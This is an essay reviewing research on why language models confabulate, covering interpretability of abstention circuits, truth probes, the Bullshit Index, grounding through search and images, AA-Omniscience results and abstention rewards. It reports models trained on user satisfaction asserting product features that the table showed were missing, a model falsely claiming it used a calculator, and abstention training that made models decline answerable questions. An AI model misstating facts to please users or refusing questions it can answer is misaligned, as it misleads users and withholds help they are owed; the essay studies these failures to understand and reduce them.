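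In an older Gemma chat model, one direction was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. The same direction is also active in ordinary text, for example on a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It seems to respond to missing information in general, whether the model or someone described in the text lacks it.

### Declining by default

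*Circuit Tracing* describes a way to follow a model's computation step by step. Researchers replace some of the model's parts with an approximation that is easier to interpret, then draw a graph of which internal features influence which others. These features are similar to the directions in a sparse autoencoder. In 2025, Anthropic applied the method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, and it continued with pickleball. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model declined to answer because it had no definite record of such a person. The graph suggests that features for declining are active by default in any chat, and that features for a familiar name switch them off. This happens for Michael Jordan, and the model answers basketball. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name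 features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The graph probably shows only part of the mechanism, because some results didn't fit it. Switching on the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline to name Jordan's sport, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" offers an explanation of one naturally occurring confabulation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write, but it declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Features for familiar names were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline for him too. The model apparently recognised his name but didn't know which papers he had written. So it invented an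 answer about the man it had more information about, which is hard to explain by saying that neither name referred to anyone.

The same researchers compared two calculations. For the square root of 0.64, the graph contained steps that worked out the square root of 64. For the cosine of 23,423, the output included a claim that the model had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. They called this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, but allowed that their method might have missed something. On Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account, the square root answer would be bullshit too. Using the word for both hides the difference between working out an answer and making one up, which someone relying on the answer would want to know about.

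### Questions without an answer

A model can have a signal that it should decline and still answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how often this happens. Before a model generates its first token, it has a score for every possible one. They took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an admission of ignorance:

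Δ = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

If Δ is above zero, the model should answer. This matched what the models went on to do 97.6 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from three collections. Some were answerable, while others had no definite answer, were about a passage that didn't contain the answer, or needed a document the researchers had removed. If the models couldn't detect when an answer was missing, Δ should be no higher for answerable questions than for the others, and the AUROC should be near 0.5. The AUROC averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Even so, Δ was above zero for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent in the best model to 41 per cent in the worst.

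Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5 per cent. The components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Removing the components that promote answering lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen components, so they also help to distinguish the two kinds of question.

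Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold cut the answers to unanswerable questions by about a third. But the models also declined 42 per cent of the answerable questions, up from 32. They had become more cautious without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A small network that read each component's activity separately made the right decision 81 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more often than Δ alone, and wrongly declined only 13 per cent of answerable questions. The models therefore contained information about which questions to decline that their output didn't fully reflect.

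Two of the three collections test whether a model notices that something is missing from its prompt, which requires reading rather than memory. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthday. It is good evidence that models can detect missing information, but most of the gaps it tests differ from those that lead models to invent citations.

### Asking more than once

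Researchers can also look for doubt without opening the model. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own answers and measured the probability they gave to the word "True". Another method, semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, compares several answers to one question. It groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" all mean the same, so H is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai have three meanings with a share of one third each, so H is log 3, or about 1.1. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

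Unstable answers are a good sign of a gap in a model's knowledge, but the method can't detect a gap when the model gives the same unsupported answer every time. This may be why it did badly when Nguyen and colleagues tried it on their unanswerable questions, where its AUROC averaged about 0.53 across the ten models.

### A measure of indifference

If a model's estimate of what is true can be separated from what it asserts, then researchers can measure how closely the two agree. Liang and colleagues do this with their Bullshit Index. For each statement, p is the probability that the model gives to its being true when it answers a multiple-choice question, and y is 1 if the model's ordinary output asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. With r for the correlation between p and y,

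Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Imagine a car dealer who gives two cars a 0.9 probability of being sound and two others a probability of 0.1. An honest dealer calls only the first pair sound, so r is 1 and the index is 0. A liar calls only the other pair sound. Then r is −1 and the index is again 0, because the liar's claims still depend on the estimates. A dealer who calls one car from each pair sound gets an r of 0 and an index of 1. (A dealer who calls every car sound gets no score at all, because the correlation needs claims of both kinds. That is an awkward gap in a measure of bullshit.)

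Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In an imaginary shop, the model could see a table of product features, but the customer couldn't. The index rose by 0.285 after training. When the table gave no information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, the rate at which Llama-3-8b claimed that it did rose from 21 to 85 per cent. When the table showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 12 to 68 per cent. The models' estimates changed much less than their claims, which suggests that they had largely kept track of the facts but stopped reporting them.

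Only the case with the blank entry resembles confabulation, because a model that contradicts the table has the right answer in its prompt. The training was also an extreme version of what DeVilling complains about, so the size of the effect may be different in commercial chatbots.

The index can't support the view that models have nothing like beliefs. If p were meaningless noise, r would be about zero before training as well as after it, so the index would already have been near its maximum of 1. Because it rose by 0.285, the correlation must have had a size of at least 0.285 before training. Liang and colleagues accept this and call p the model's effective belief. A sceptic may reply that p is just another output, obtained by asking in a different way, and that the index merely measures inconsistency between two sets of outputs. That is a reasonable description of the method, but it implies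 that the models have no estimate of the truth to disregard, so a high score can't show that they are indifferent to it.

### Probes for truth

Probes avoid this problem by measuring the internal activity directly, but they can detect something that only correlates with wrong answers. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, a probe can score well by measuring length, but it will then fail on new questions where right and wrong answers are similar in length. Researchers have repeatedly reported such failures.

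To reduce the problem, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small models answer trivia questions, then added "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to detect whether the added word matched the answer's correctness. A right answer with "True" and a wrong answer with "False" both counted as a match, so the length or style of the answer was no help by itself.

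They trained the probes on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and tested them without further training on two others, HaluEval and PopQA. Many of PopQA's questions are about obscure subjects.

| Test questions | Ordinary probe | Probe with "True" or "False" added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same collection as in training) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The ordinary probe was slightly better on TriviaQA and clearly worse on other datasets, as one would expect if it had partly learned quirks of TriviaQA. Across all three models, the new probes scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on HaluEval and between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA. These scores are better than chance but far too low to rely on. At 0.68, the probe gives the higher score to the wrong answer in about a third of pairs. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the probes at the end of the answer, with no added word,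 they worked for Gemma but barely or not at all for the other two models.

Other failures come from the choice of training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly on text in a chat format. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how a probe can fail even though the information is present in the model. If every training example shows a model giving the answer that its instructions prescribe, a probe can't separate the truth from the prescribed answer, and it may track the prescribed answer when the two differ. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 16 models, notes that many statements are neither true nor false because they concern made-up things. Probes that learned only to separate true statements from false ones generalized less well than a probe that also allowed for "neither".

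If nothing inside a model distinguished recall from invention, these scores should be near 0.5. Most are higher, but the results don't yet show what the probes are detecting.

### Familiar, plausible or true?

Someone who accepts the octopus argument can accept all of these measurements. The directions that Ferrando and colleagues found mark whether Gemma can complete facts about a name, which depends on its training text, and not whether anybody bears the name. A spellchecker underlines "Joordan" and not "Jordan", but this doesn't show that it can refer to the basketball player. Bender and Koller's octopus could do at least as well, since he keeps track of which words he has come across and which other words appeared with them. A truth probe may have the same problem. True statements usually resemble the training text more than false ones do, so the probe might be measuring that resemblance.

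Some researchers who build probes share the suspicion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and suggests that probes capture an overlap between what people widely believe and what is true. According to *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), the internal separation between true and false statements weakens when researchers change only how the statements look, even where the model normally answers correctly. The paper concludes that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data. But it also finds that the separation was not reliably more robust for topics whose text the models predicted better, which fits that conclusion less well.

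The best evidence for the deflationary reading comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They separated two kinds of error. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model may produce "Portland" with hardly any information about her. Given the same words about Barack Obama, it may produce "Chicago" because the two names so often occur together. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. If the model's probabilities then changed by more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as driven by association. (Their example of a correct answer produced by association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself a mistake. He taught there.)

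In Llama-3-8B, existing detection methods distinguished errors without an association from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for errors driven by association. When trained to decline, the model learned to decline 82 per cent of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33 per cent of those that had led to associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal states show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. They acknowledge that their sorting method builds in some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers, but interventions on other parts of the model also supported their conclusion.

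This may also explain the modest success of Bhandari and colleagues' probes. Their method removes clues such as length, but right answers are still more likely than wrong ones to be recalled rather than invented, so a probe that detected recall would still score above 0.5.

About 16 per cent of the errors that Llama made in this study look like recall. These errors are more common for famous people. Among answers about the most popular subjects, 14 per cent were errors of this kind and 34 per cent were errors without an association. So the claim that recall and invention look alike inside a model is wrong for most of the errors in the study, though roughly right for the rest.

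The errors that come from association don't suggest that reference is missing, though. People who call Sydney the capital of Australia also follow a strong association, and they can still refer to Sydney. Their feeling of remembering might be as strong as when they call Paris the capital of France.

The deflationist is right that recognising a name isn't the same as referring to someone, and none of these experiments shows that "Jordan" refers to Jordan when Gemma uses it. But if Gemma is only recognising names, then a record of what was in its training text is enough to tell Batkin from Jordan, and a system without reference would have some means of avoiding inventions. The bridging premise, read as a claim about performance, denies this. People rely on a similar record. Someone who declines to name Michael Batkin's sport does so because the name is unfamiliar, without having checked whether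 he exists.

### Hogwarts and the Ondari River

Familiarity, plausibility and truth usually go together, so an experiment needs cases in which they come apart.

| Statement | Familiar? | Plausible? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goldfish forget everything within seconds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hogwarts is a real school | The name is | No | No |
| Dededo is in Guam | To few people | Yes | Yes |
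| The Ondari River is a real river | No | Yes | No |

A familiarity detector should respond to Hogwarts much as it does to Surat, and a plausibility detector should accept the goldfish example. Only a truth detector should accept Surat and Dededo and reject the others.

The closest test for misconceptions is in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which uses a truth probe and a second probe for falsehoods that people believed in some past era. The two probes' directions are almost at right angles, so moving along one hardly changes the reading on the other. The truth probe therefore doesn't seem to be measuring whether people once believed a statement, but the paper warns that the probe may track coherence or likelihood. Past errors are also an easier test than current ones, because modern text often mentions them to correct them. A harder test would use misconceptions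 that most of the training text repeats.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared fictional statements, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, with invented ones, such as that Norminsk is in Jamoates. They first recorded which true statements each of 21 models accepted, then put 100 fictional or invented statements before the question. After invented statements about cities, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted before. After fictional ones, it stopped accepting 27 per cent. The invented statements have no bearing on where real cities are, so the models' answers about truth depend a good deal on the text that precedes the question.

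The internal activity looked steadier than the model's answers. Dies and colleagues retrained their probes with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. Fewer than 2 per cent of the true statements about cities then lost their "true" classification, and fewer than 8 per cent did in any subject. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from changing a prompt, because retraining a probe is a different intervention. The results still suggest that a model can answer differently while the information that separates true statements from others largely remains.

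Tests that use names have to control for how the names look, since a model could reject "Karvistan" just because its spelling seems invented. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) therefore includes real countries with unusual names, such as Vanuatu, and obscure questions, such as the capital of Nauru (a risky choice, since Nauru has no official capital). A detector that rejected both Vanuatu and Karvistan would be responding to how the names look.

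Famous fictional names give the clearest result. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability of each answer. Their score is the average probability of "real" for 24 things that exist minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so a model that separates them perfectly gets 1. The score was high for well-known fictions, such as Hogwarts and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner*, even after the researchers had trained the model to go along with false facts in its prompt. This test measured only the models' output, but the difference in output must come from some difference inside. Familiarity can't be that difference, because Hogwarts is far better known than most real schools.

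A deflationist will answer that the training text presents Hogwarts as fictional, so the model has only learned another fact about words. The model surely did learn from text that Hogwarts is fictional, but people learn it the same way, since few readers of *Harry Potter* have checked for themselves whether the castle exists.

Invented names are harder, because no one has written that they are fictional. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) assembled real, fictional and made-up names and discarded any that a post-trained model misclassified as real or unreal. Only five were discarded, four of them made-up names that the model classified as real. At most, a model can detect that it has never encountered a name like the Ondari River. The same is true of many small rivers that exist, so a person who knew only that would have to check a map to find out whether the river was real.

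## What reduces confabulation?

Someone who has never heard of the Ondari River can look for it on a map or say they don't know whether it exists. Developers have given language models both options. They connect models to search engines, documents and other tools, and they train models to decline questions they can't answer. Many developers also train models on pictures, which links words to something other than words. If the strong version of the deflationary forecast is right, none of this should reduce confabulation by much. If missing grounding is a main cause of confabulation, training on pictures should help in a way that extra text does not.

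### Looking it up

The best way to measure the effect of search would be to ask a model the same questions with and without it. FACTS, a group of tests from Google DeepMind (2025), instead has separate questions for what a model remembers and what it can find by searching. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35 per cent lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the memory questions and 55 per cent lower on the search questions. Because the questions differ, we can't tell from these figures how many errors search prevented.

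The study of similar scientists gives a cleaner test of whether documents help, because it kept the questions the same and added written profiles of both candidates. The profiles removed nearly all of the errors, so more text was enough to make models choose the true answer over the plausible one. The test was easy, though, because there were only two options and the researchers had already found the right documents.

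A model that has to find its own documents can search for the wrong thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced a test of factual knowledge, gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know what the letters stand for might search for "Multi Client Persistence". Hicks, Humphries and Slater were right to predict this kind of trouble, but a person who misunderstood the abbreviation would run the same useless search, and the remedy in both cases is to learn what it means.

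A search can also work and still return something false. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated summary above the search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao 2025) opens with this case. It isn't quite a confabulation, because the system repeated the story instead of inventing it. It still gives the deflationist some support, since getting a joke means recognising what its writer intended, and Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form can't recover communicative intents. But people also fall for April Fool's stories, perhaps more easily when they read them at another time of year.

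Shao cites a study by Volk and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT about topics with broad scientific consensus. ChatGPT made up 0.6 per cent of the academic references it gave, a far smaller share than in earlier studies. Much has been written about such topics, so the figure may not hold for obscure ones.

Documents and search results don't provide grounding, but a person would also need more text to avoid many of the same errors. Nobody can perceive a legal precedent, so a lawyer who wants to know whether the case Varghese exists has to search a legal database. A clock is a more interesting tool because its reading depends on something other than text, but the model receives that reading as a few digits, which would work just as well if a user typed them.

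### Adding pictures

Developers train image-and-text models partly on photographs paired with words, which Bender and Koller left out of their thought experiment about the jumping dogs. Such models predate the octopus paper, as segyges points out in *polly wants a better argument*, citing Show and Tell, a captioning system from 2015. These models can link the word "dog" to pictures of dogs, which is at least a thin kind of grounding. If missing reference causes confabulation, they should confabulate less than models trained on text alone.

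The benefit should be easiest to see when the question is about a picture in the prompt. In POPE, a standard test, the model must say whether a particular object is in a picture. About half of the objects are absent, so random guessing would score around 50 out of 100. Eight small models scored between 84 and 89, according to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*. On HallusionBench, a harder test that includes optical illusions and altered images, the same models scored only 42 to 52.

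*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that image-and-text models often describe an essential part of an object as visible after someone has removed it from the picture. For example, a model might report a handle on a mug that has none. This is strictly a misreading, not a confabulation, but it still casts doubt on the idea that grounding keeps a model to the facts. The model has had plenty of opportunity to learn what handles look like, yet it describes the mug as mugs usually are. Training on more photographs could even strengthen this tendency, since nearly every mug in them has a handle.

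Models also tended to score lowest on the image questions in Google DeepMind's tests. Those questions may be harder than the others, so the low scores aren't evidence that images make models less accurate.

A deflationist can reply that captioned photographs are a poor substitute for living in the world. In a February 2026 lecture, Bender called comparisons between language models and children misleading, because children learn language in "socially rich, socially situated interactions". On this view, a model trained on captions lacks most of what a child has, so we shouldn't expect much from it. That may well be right, but then the prediction about grounding concerns a kind of learner that nobody has built. People do learn this way, and they confabulate too.

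Training on pictures might also reduce errors about things that no picture shows. If it did, we couldn't yet tell whether the improvement came from the pictures' link to things or from the extra information they carry. Comparing training on photographs with training on equally informative descriptions would settle this, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

### Knowing and guessing

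The most useful figures on how often models confabulate without a search engine or documents come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. Models are told to answer only if they are confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

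One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A second model does the grading. It should mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of not knowing the exact value as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

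hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

A wrong answer lowers the net score as much as a right one raises it, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer.

The December 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* show how much this difference matters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, and the highest net score, at 67. Out of every 100 questions, then, it gets 79 right and 79 − 67 = 12 wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9. It is wrong on only about 12 per cent of all questions, but its hallucination rate, which counts only the questions it doesn't get right, is 12/21, or about 57 per cent. (The published figures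 are whole numbers, so the true rate could be from about 51 to 63 per cent.)

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, so it gives wrong answers to at most about 4 questions in 100. But it also answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.2, versions of which have the three highest net scores. The lowest of those three scores is 64. Gemini scores no higher than that and gives few wrong answers, so its accuracy is at most about 66 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a hallucination rate of 8 per cent. It also gives fewer wrong answers than Claude, but its accuracy is almost certainly far lower.

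The hallucination rate can rise even when a model makes no more errors. Suppose Claude learned the answers to the 9 questions in 100 that it had declined or partly answered. It would then get 88 right and still get 12 wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 100 per cent. The 12 in 100 is a better guide to how often to expect a false answer, though it applies only to questions chosen for their difficulty and would presumably be much lower in everyday use.

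Models' knowledge and their tendency to guess already varied independently when the test came out in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro, which followed soon afterwards, beat the previous best accuracy by 14 percentage points but had the same 88 per cent hallucination rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of wrong answers in the table can be calculated from the other two columns.

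| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 gave as many correct answers as Grok 4 but many more wrong ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as either, and the fewest wrong answers of the five models. Only three of the 36 models in the original study had a net score above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

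We can't compare these figures directly with those for December 2026, because Artificial Analysis has changed the questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out those that had become too easy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Later results on the original questions, in *AA-Omniscience*, give a fairer comparison. The best net score rose from 4.8 to 44, and the best accuracy from 39 to 67 per cent. MiniCPM5-1B, another very small model, had a hallucination rate of 1 per cent, whereas the lowest rate at launch was 26 per cent.

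In version 1.1, there is little sign that developers trained their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis made public. The net scores of 86 models were on average only 0.2 points apart on the public and private questions.

The launch results also offer a rough check on whether pictures help with facts in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepts images, had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 405B. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that pictures make models guess more. But if a link to pictures generally protected models from making things up, we wouldn't expect the model that accepts images to have such a higher rate.

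### Rewarding "I don't know"

Guessing can fall without any gain in knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer version attempted 70 per cent of the questions, down from 82, and its hallucination rate fell from 61 to 36 per cent, while its accuracy stayed the same. The hallucination rates and the net scores, which were 14 for the older version and 26 for the newer one, imply that both versions answered about 46 per cent of the questions correctly, and that wrong answers fell from about 33 to about 20 per cent of all questions.

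The extra questions the newer model declined were almost all ones it would have gotten wrong. If it had just become more cautious in general, and had picked those questions at random from the ones the older model attempted, more than half would have been questions the older model got right, and accuracy would have dropped by about seven points. Anthropic may have changed other things between the two versions, but it is hard to see how a model could decline so selectively without some way of telling what it doesn't know.

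Studies of abstention training show how developers can produce such a change and what drawbacks it can have. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model responds to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday with three wrong dates and one "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, all four get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. But whenever a guess at some other question happens to be right, it scores higher than "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a reward of this kind quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing.

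The alternative is a three-way reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an admission of ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. The average for the four birthday answers is then −0.75. The admission is 0.75 above the average and each wrong date is 0.25 below it, so training makes the admission more likely. On a question where the model gives one right answer and three admissions, the average is 0.25, and training makes the right answer more likely. In the *TruthRL* experiments, this reward kept admissions of ignorance at a meaningful level.

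The three-way reward can also teach a model to abstain too much. Early in training, a model often fails on questions that it could learn to get right. When its attempts at these questions are all either wrong answers or admissions that it doesn't know, the reward always favours the admissions. *KARL* (2026) found that abstention rose rapidly under this reward while accuracy fell, and that the model didn't recover. With the simpler right-or-wrong reward, accuracy rose steadily, but the model stopped abstaining altogether.

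The reason a model can get stuck is fairly simple. Once it declines every time, every answer in the group earns 0 and none is above the average, so the reward no longer pushes it in any direction. *Abstention as an Action* (2026), which develops a theory of such collapses, presents them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors. Its own remedy is close to a method by Damani and colleagues, in which the model always answers but also states a confidence, q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward has the form

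reward = w₁y − w₂(q − y)²

The second part is a penalty based on the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability estimate is. On average, the penalty is smallest when q is the true chance of being right, which gives the model an incentive to report its uncertainty accurately. The weight on correctness, w₁, has to be larger than the weight on confidence, w₂. Otherwise, an absurd answer can score higher than the model's best guess. For example, suppose that w₁ is 1, w₂ is 2, and the best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Giving that guess with q = 0.1 has an expected score of 0.1 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.08, while giving an absurd answer with q = 0 scores 0.

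A gentler method is to vary the reward a model gets for admitting ignorance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. The tests included mathematics problems, where a model can often work out an answer it hasn't seen, so the right reward may be different for facts it has to recall, such as birthdays.

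Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* describes abstention training in a small commercial model. The developers added a stage of reinforcement learning meant to teach the model to decline questions beyond its reliable knowledge without losing what it knew. By the company's measurements on AA-Omniscience, wrong answers fell from about 86 per cent of questions in the previous version to about 33 per cent, while right answers rose from 7.3 to 8.7 per cent. But the new version was also trained on more than three times as much pretraining text, and it reasons before it answers. Either change could have added right answers, which might hide a loss caused by the abstention training. In the same tests, Qwen3.5-4B, a rival model with half as many parameters, got 17 per cent right but had a hallucination rate of 83 per cent.

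The tests that developers want their models to pass have also begun to change. Kalai and colleagues had complained that most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, now gives a weight of 10 per cent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucination, measured as 1 minus the hallucination rate. This is an improvement, but using the hallucination rate can lower a model's score when it learns more. Claude Fable 5.2 earns about 10 of these 15 points. If it learned the answers to the 9 questions in 100 that it declines to answer, and still got 12 wrong, its hallucination rate would rise to 100 per cent and it would earn only 8.8. The net score doesn't have this fault, because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

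### What could still count against the account?

A deflationist can accept all of these results. Shao grants that search and filters can improve accuracy, but holds that hallucinations will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. Bender still maintains that language models' only input is form. On this view, search engines and learned refusals affect how often a model produces falsehoods without changing what kind of system it is.

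This is a fair description of search. A model with a search engine is a larger system than the model alone, and the errors may well come back if someone disconnects the search engine. The description fits abstention training less well, because that training changes the same network that produces the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also both generate text one token at a time, so that can't explain why one had a hallucination rate of 61 per cent and the other 36 per cent. It might still be part of the reason neither rate is zero.

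segyges argues that defenders of the parrot argument face a dilemma. If the argument covers only systems trained to predict strings, it doesn't apply to today's leading models, which have also learned from images and from rewards for right answers. Using it against those models would be like proving that a telegraph can't carry video and concluding that television is impossible. If the argument is supposed to cover them anyway, it goes beyond its own premises. This is a little quick, because today's models still learn a great deal from predicting text, and a deflationist could argue that the later training adds nothing that matters. But that would need an argument of its own, and the octopus paper doesn't contain one.

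The strong forecast is that confabulation will stay high whatever developers add, and on AA-Omniscience that forecast has largely failed. Wrong answers fell by more than a third between two versions of Claude Opus, without a loss of right ones. Court filings with invented citations have kept increasing, but their number also depends on how many lawyers use chatbots and how many check the output. A deflationist could still argue that training has only masked the tendency to confabulate. Researchers could test this by checking whether models trained to abstain on some subjects go back to guessing on others. No one has yet run the experiment with photographs and descriptions, so the prediction about grounding is still open.

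However, if the account is only about what a model is, no error rate could be evidence against it, so the fake precedents in the Avianca case can't be evidence for it either.

In her lecture, Bender also advises sceptical consumers of AI products to ask whether there is any reason to believe that the input provides enough information to produce accurate output. This is a very good question to ask about a chatbot that is answering a lawyer without a legal database. The question is about information, and it would be just as good if the chatbot's words referred.
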